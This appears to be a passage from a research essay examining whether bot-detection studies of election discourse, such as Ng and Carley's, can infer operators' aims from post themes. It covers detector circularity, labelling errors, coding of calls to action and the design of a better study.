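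The 2022 midterm elections could also have pushed the two sides apart. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and did not find the same polarisation, which makes the elections a less likely explanation. The data cover only ChatGPT's first three months, and people and bot operators have far better models now.

### People who post model-written text

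Most of the commenters in the r/politics study were probably people, since all of them had commented in the forum during 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared. Neither "bot" nor "human" describes an account whose owner asks a model for a reply, reads it and pastes it into a thread. A person controls the posting, so the account is not a bot, but calling it "human" would suggest that the person also wrote the words.

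| | A person posts it | Software posts it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | Ordinary user | Bot that schedules or reposts people's messages |
| A model wrote the text | Neither label fits well | Language-model bot |

A detector based on wording sorts accounts by the rows of this table, while one based on timing sorts them by the columns, so the two could give different results for the same account and both be correct. The Zurich accounts are a borderline case because the researchers said they had reviewed every comment before it went up.

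Text written by a language model also makes it harder to infer what a person wants. Readers can't tell from a comment alone whether the voter who posted it agrees with every word, or asked for help with grammar and got back a more partisan argument than they intended.

### Reddit's checks on whether users are human

Reddit introduced stricter rules for accounts in March 2026, including a requirement that some users prove they are human. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2 November 2026), Reddit asks for proof only when it already suspects that an account is automated, so it doesn't check covert bots that arouse no suspicion.

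Passing the check would not show who wrote an account's posts or who was paying for them. The staff of the Internet Research Agency and the teenagers in Arizona were people, and so is anyone who pastes replies from a chatbot.

Reddit also uses AI to remove unwanted content. Its updated systems block about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that part of the effort targets AI-written marketing. Marketers have a strong incentive to post on Reddit because chatbots often cite it. Neither the spam figures nor the campaign against marketing shows how many political bots Reddit removes.

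Votes are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because anyone can buy them. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for two cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth could raise a planted post's score to the level of posts that chatbots quote. The example was about product recommendations, but a political operator could buy the same votes.

Reddit could learn much more about what share of accounts in election threads are automated by checking a random sample of them. It currently checks accounts that are already under suspicion, so even a complete record of the results would show only how many of the suspected accounts were automated.

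## Whether the theme of a post shows the aim behind it

Even a perfect list of bots would not show what their operators want. Ng and Carley inferred from themes in their 2020 election data that bots spread disinformation while people advocate action, because bot-labelled accounts posted more about mail-in ballot fraud and human-labelled accounts posted more about fighting fraud. That inference requires themes that don't overlap, bot labels that don't depend on what an account writes about, and some reason to think that accounts with the same theme share a purpose.

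### A call to fight fraud is also a claim of fraud

An invented post from the week after the election might read, "Thousands of fake mail-in ballots turned up in Michigan overnight. Call your state senator today and stop the steal." It would fit four of Ng and Carley's six themes: fraud in particular states, fraud in general, mail-in ballots and calls to fight fraud. The false claim is also the reason given for calling the senator.

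*Mobilizing Manufactured Reality* (Prochaska, Duskin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a real post of this kind, which Donald Trump wrote in December 2020. He claimed it was statistically impossible for him to have lost, then added, "Big protest in D.C. on January 6th. Be there, will be wild!"

Fraud rumours come with calls to action often enough that *New Election, Same Old Story* (Prochaska, Bayar and colleagues, 2026) treats such calls as a component of the rumours. The team coded 568 rumours that circulated on Twitter around the 2020 and 2022 US elections. Most contained an actor, an object and an alleged action, such as officials bringing in suitcases of ballots. Many also included a "suggested remedy", such as a policy demand or a call to action. For example, a rumour that about 130,000 votes for Joe Biden had suddenly appeared in Michigan came with demands for investigations and recounts.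 The team coded whole rumours, mainly from summaries written by a language model, so the results don't show how often a single tweet contains both a false claim and a call to action.

A call to action can also rely on a false claim without stating it. According to *Misleading Ourselves* (2024), many Twitter users helped build the story of widespread voter fraud in 2020, but by 2022 people only had to refer to it. "Guard the drop boxes tonight" contains no false statement, yet it makes sense mainly to readers who already believe that someone is stuffing the boxes. A researcher who counted only explicit falsehoods would record this post only as a call to action.

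### One theme, several aims

Posts on the same theme can have opposite purposes. Some of the tweets about the Michigan votes mocked or refuted the rumour, and a topic model would probably group them with the tweets that spread it. In their 2023 study, Prochaska and colleagues read a random sample of 179 tweets about the false claim that officials in Arizona had handed out Sharpie pens to invalidate ballots. They set aside 38 (21%) that were off topic or disputed the claim. Ng and Carley report no similar step.

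Some operators who post about an election have no interest in who wins. Uyheng and Carley (2021), in *Computational Analysis of Bot Activity in the Asia-Pacific*, studied tweets about elections in Indonesia, the Philippines, Singapore and Taiwan. In the Singapore data, the accounts with high bot scores heavily used hashtags about buying and selling jewellery. Their operators were presumably using the election to find customers.

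Even a false claim does not reveal an intent to deceive. *Influence and Improvisation* (Starbird, DiResta and DeButts, 2023) describes the false story of widespread fraud in the 2020 election as a campaign in which political operatives and partisan media worked alongside ordinary people. An operative who knew a claim was false and a voter who believed it could post the same sentence, so the 2023 study by Prochaska and colleagues applies the word "disinformation" to the campaign as a whole and does not try to establish what each participant intended. Ng and Carley apply the word to one theme in the posts of one kind of account. That use would require evidence about the operators that the posts do not contain.

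### A detector that uses the words it will later compare

Ng and Carley's comparison is partly circular. Their detector uses the words in an account's posts to help label it as a bot or a human, and they then compare the words used by the two groups. If some words raise the bot score, accounts that use them are more likely to be labelled bots, whoever runs them.

The detector averages the probabilities it gets from each part of an account. Suppose a Reddit user's username gets a bot probability of 0.45, the account data get 0.50, and the posts get 0.40. The average is 0.45, so the detector labels the user human. If the same user wrote about a subject that was common among the bots in the training data, the posts might get 0.70, which would raise the average to 0.55 and change the label to bot.

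In this example, the posts make up a third of the average. For a Twitter account with all five parts, they would make up a fifth, so the same change in the posts would move the average by 0.06 instead of 0.10. Circularity could therefore have a larger effect on Reddit, where Ng and Carley also found both parts of their contrast to be strongest.

An invented case shows how far this could go. Imagine a conversation among 1,000 people and no bots, in which 400 people write about mail-in ballots and 600 call for action. The detector wrongly flags 30% of the people who write about ballots and 15% of those who call for action:

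| | All | Labelled bot | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write about mail-in ballots | 400 | 120 | 280 |
| Call for action | 600 | 90 | 510 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 | 790 |
| Share who write about ballots | 40% | 57% | 35% |

Every account here belongs to a person, yet the accounts labeled "bots" write mostly about ballots and those labeled "humans" mostly call for action, as in Ng and Carley's results. A larger sample would not help, because with a million people and the same error rates, the percentages would be the same and the difference would be highly statistically significant.

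Ng and Carley do not report the detector's error rates for each theme, so nobody knows whether they really differed this much. They could find out fairly easily. The detector can label accounts with missing data, so they could leave out the posts and self-descriptions, label the accounts again and see whether the gap in themes remained. They could also run the detector on real people's accounts, such as those of the registered voters whom Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified. Any difference in themes between the "bots" and "humans" in that group would come almost entirely from the detector.

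Uyheng and Carley's earlier study of the four Asian elections did not have this problem. To avoid "a circular argument", they used the simplest version of BotHunter, which relies mainly on features of the user's account, and checked that it used none of the features they planned to analyse.

They then compared the hashtags of accounts that scored above 0.8 with those of accounts that scored below 0.2. They calculated each hashtag's share of each group's hashtag use. The correlation between the two groups' shares ranged from 0.47 to 0.96 across the four countries, so hashtags popular with one group tended to be popular with the other. Some hashtags, including partisan ones, were still much more common among the bot-labelled accounts. Hashtags are only a rough guide to themes, but with less circular labels, bots and people looked fairly similar in at least some of these elections.

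A bot detector that ignores the text of posts can still produce labels that are linked to themes. If people who write about ballot fraud also post or retweet more, a detector based on activity will flag them as bots more often. The supersharers of fake news in 2020 were people of this kind.

### Random errors hide real differences

Labelling errors unrelated to what accounts post have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 12% bots and a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the measured difference would be only about a third of the real one. If 50% of real bots and 30% of people write about mail-in ballots, the study would show 37% among accounts labelled as bots and 31% among those labelled as human. A researcher could easily dismiss that six-point difference as unimportant.

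A measured gap may therefore be too large or too small. At these error rates, a gap of 15 points could come from a real difference of about 47 points if the errors were random, or from no difference if the detector was reacting to the words. Both kinds of error probably occur together. To separate them, researchers would need the detector's error rates for each theme, which they could estimate by checking a sample of accounts from each theme by hand.

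### How researchers name and count themes

The way researchers name and merge a topic model's word lists can also change the result. Suppose that one list contains "stop", "steal", "fraud" and "ballots". It could go with the calls to fight fraud or with voter fraud in general. In these invented figures, that decision determines which group appears to call for action more:

| | Bot-labelled | Human-labelled |
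|---|---|---|
| Posts under lists that are clearly calls to action | 14% | 12% |
| Posts under the "stop the steal" list | 9% | 15% |
| Calls to action, if the researchers include "stop the steal" | 23% | 27% |
| Calls to action, if they put it under fraud in general | 14% | 12% |

Two people could name and merge the lists separately, without knowing which group each list came from. Comparing their results would show how much the finding depends on how the lists are named and merged. Ng and Carley do not report such a check.

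The more recent study of Brazil has a similar weakness. Bal and Pacheco tried between 5 and 30 topics and kept 20 because those topics were the easiest to interpret. They trained separate models for bots and people, so a topic in one model has no exact counterpart in the other, and they could not measure how much each group posted on the same topic. They also removed hashtags before the analysis, which removed any slogan or appeal written as a hashtag.

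Percentages can mislead even when the themes are clear. If a bot posts ten claims about ballots and two calls to protest, while a person posts one of each, the bot has made twice as many calls to protest. But such calls make up only 17% of the bot's posts, compared with 50% of the person's, so the person seems more interested in action. Bots often post more than people, so a study that reports only percentages may understate how much bots promote a theme that makes up a small share of their posts.

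Ng and Carley give no margin of error for their percentages, which matters mainly on Reddit. If a quarter of the roughly 1,500 posts by bot-labelled accounts there were about mail-in ballots and each post were independent, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. But posts by the same account tend to be alike, which increases the margin. Statisticians measure this with the design effect:

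design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ (rho) is how similar an account's posts are to one another, from 0 to 1, and m is the average number of posts by the same account, taken across posts rather than accounts. If ten busy accounts wrote 60 posts each and 850 others wrote the remaining 900, m would be about 25. With a ρ of 0.5, the design effect would be about 13, so the 1,500 posts would be only as informative as about 115 independent ones. The margin of error would rise to about eight points, enough to reverse the order of two themes of similar size. To allow for this, researchers can repeatedly draw random samples of accounts, keeping each account's posts together, and see how much the percentages vary.

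### Coding calls to action directly

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by reading posts and recording whether each one contains a call to action. *Detecting Calls to Action in Multimodal Content* (Achmann-Denkler, Haim and colleagues, 2024) did this for German parties and leading candidates on Instagram in the two weeks before the 2021 federal election. It defines a call to action as a statement or prompt that explicitly encourages the audience to take immediate action. This includes appeals to vote or donate, and invitations to comment on a post or visit a party's website.

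At least three people coded each of 1,388 texts, which included captions, words in images and video transcripts. Their agreement was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team treated the majority's answer as correct. The majority answers agreed much more closely with one researcher's codes (0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure), but that researcher was also one of the coders, so the two sets of codes were not fully independent.

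Achmann-Denkler and colleagues then trained a language model on these texts and on extra examples generated by GPT-4o. It achieved a macro F1 of 0.93, which is the average of its F1 scores for texts with a call and texts without one. Of the texts it labeled as containing a call, 98% did, and it found 81% of the calls. That is accurate enough to compare two groups if the model misses calls equally often in both. But it missed three of the four calls in the transcripts of videos from Instagram stories, which disappear after a day, so it may miss more calls from a group that relies heavily on such videos.

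The results also show why the frequency of calls is a poor guide to aims. The Greens included a call in 60% of their permanent posts and 5% of their stories. For the liberal FDP, the figures were 70% and 6%. Both parties presumably wanted votes in both formats, yet they included calls about twelve times as often in permanent posts as in stories. Bots often rely on retweets, so a similar gap between bots and people could come from how they post, even if the bots' operators want the same things as other users.

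Automated coding has worked well on Twitter too. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues cite a 2020 working paper in which a similar model scored an F1 of 0.92 for detecting calls to action in political tweets from the 2016 US election.

Comments by ordinary Reddit users are harder to code. Pera and Aiello (2025), in *Extracting Participation in Collective Action from Social Media*, asked paid workers to sort comments into five categories: describing a shared problem or its solution, calling on others to act, intending to act, reporting action already taken, and none of these. They began with 2,100 comments but kept only 369 after discarding unreliable workers and comments without a clear majority. Agreement on these was high (alpha 0.86), partly because the filtering had removed many of the difficult cases. When Pera and Aiello themselves coded 80 comments with a more detailed guide, their alpha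 was 0.69. Their best model had an F1 of 0.64 for calls to action, in a test with only 39 such comments.

Pera and Aiello also ran a topic model on their test comments. Most of its 14 topics were split almost evenly between comments that expressed some form of participation in collective action and comments that did not, so a comment's topic revealed little about whether its author was taking part. This is only indirect evidence about calls to action, because about 70% of the comments that expressed participation merely described a problem or a solution.

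One of their rules would not suit a study of election fraud claims. If a comment fitted several categories, the workers had to choose the one closest to action, so the invented post about Michigan would be coded only as a call and its false claim would not be recorded. The 2023 study by Prochaska and colleagues, which coded 953 tweets about three false stories, avoids this by recording fraud claims and attempts to mobilise readers separately.

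That study also distinguishes two kinds of mobilisation. "Tactical" mobilisation gives people a specific way to act, such as a number to call about Sharpies at their polling place. "Informal" mobilisation builds a group's sense of identity or prepares it to act later, and includes commands that lead to no specific action, such as "don't trust the media". "Stop the steal", on its own, seems closer to the informal kind. Ng and Carley's theme of calls to fight fraud was built largely around that slogan, so it may contain many posts without a specific call to action.

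### Bots that ask people to act

Calls to action can come from bots as well as people. In *Botivist*, Savage, Monroy-Hernandez and Hollerer (2015) used Twitter bots to recruit volunteers against corruption in Latin America. The accounts' profiles identified them as bots. The software looked for people who had just tweeted the Spanish word for "corruption" or "impunity", then mentioned three of them in a tweet asking them to work together on solutions.

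The bots sent 376 of these calls, divided equally among four versions:

| Version of the call | People who replied | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 94 | 204 |
| Request plus what people might lose | 31 | 53 |
| Request plus what people might gain | 27 | 74 |
| Request plus a message of solidarity | 23 | 92 |

Of the 1,128 people the bots contacted, 175 (about 16%) replied, and more than 80% of those who replied made relevant proposals. The plain request worked best, and some attempts at persuasion led people to discuss whether bots should be involved in social problems at all.

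The experiment had no human-run accounts for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have recruited more volunteers. Suggesting ideas on Twitter is also much easier than going to a protest. But the experiment does show that bots can call for action and get a response. The bots delivered messages that one of the researchers wrote and activists revised. A detector that labeled these accounts as bots and a coder who labeled their posts as calls to action would both be correct.

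The same paper reports that the winning party in Mexico's 2012 presidential election used more than 10,000 bots to swamp online discussion. Activists and the party thus used the same kind of account for very different purposes. Bots have also promoted calls to action in elections, such as the Russian videos in 2026 that urged viewers not to support Democrats.

A bot's message might even contradict its operator's aim. Li and colleagues found that contact with bots preceded weaker ties among Black Lives Matter supporters, and they suggest that this had little to do with what the bots posted. They did not test that idea directly, because they compared levels of contact rather than the content of messages. If they are right, an operator could use bots that praise a movement to weaken it, and researchers who sorted posts by theme would count those bots as supporters.

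### A study that would settle the question

A decisive study would extend the comparison within operators described earlier. It would need several known operators who each use both software and people, and records of which posts came from software. It could include accounts that a platform has linked to an operator, bots that a campaign has declared, and volunteers who let researchers see how they post. If records were missing, researchers could use a detector that ignores text, after measuring its errors on a sample of the same accounts.

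The researchers would then draw random posts from each account, matching bots and people by platform, week and type of post. Otherwise, a difference between retweets and original posts could be mistaken for a difference in aims. The German parties' stories, for example, differed from their permanent posts.

Coders would see only the text and any images, in random order, with no usernames or profiles. For each post they would answer separate questions:

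- Does it state or imply a false claim about the election?
- Does it dispute such a claim?
- Does it ask readers to do something specific?

The coders would also guess whether each post came from a bot. If they guessed much better than chance, the researchers would have to consider whether those guesses had influenced the coders' other answers.

The comparison would be by account and within each operator, so that a few busy accounts, or one operator with many bots, could not determine the result. The number of accounts would be manageable. Suppose that 20% of bots' posts and 30% of people's posts contain a specific call to action, and that coders read one post per account. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many accounts:

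n = 7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

If the researchers used labels from the detector in the 12% example, the ten-point difference would shrink to about three points, and they would need roughly ten times as many accounts to detect it. Reliable records of who or what posted each message would greatly reduce the coding required. But thousands of accounts from one operator would mostly reflect that operator's habits, so researchers would learn more by adding operators than by adding accounts.

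To test whether themes reveal aims, the researchers would also need evidence of each operator's aims from outside the posts, such as contracts, internal instructions or the prompts that AI companies have found. A second group of coders could read a sample of each account's posts and choose the most likely aim from a list, such as winning votes, discouraging voters, selling products or spreading a sincere belief. If their choices matched the documents much more often than chance, themes would be useful evidence of aims. If they mistook paid posts for sincere ones about as often as they recognised them, researchers would have to study aims through records of what the operators did.
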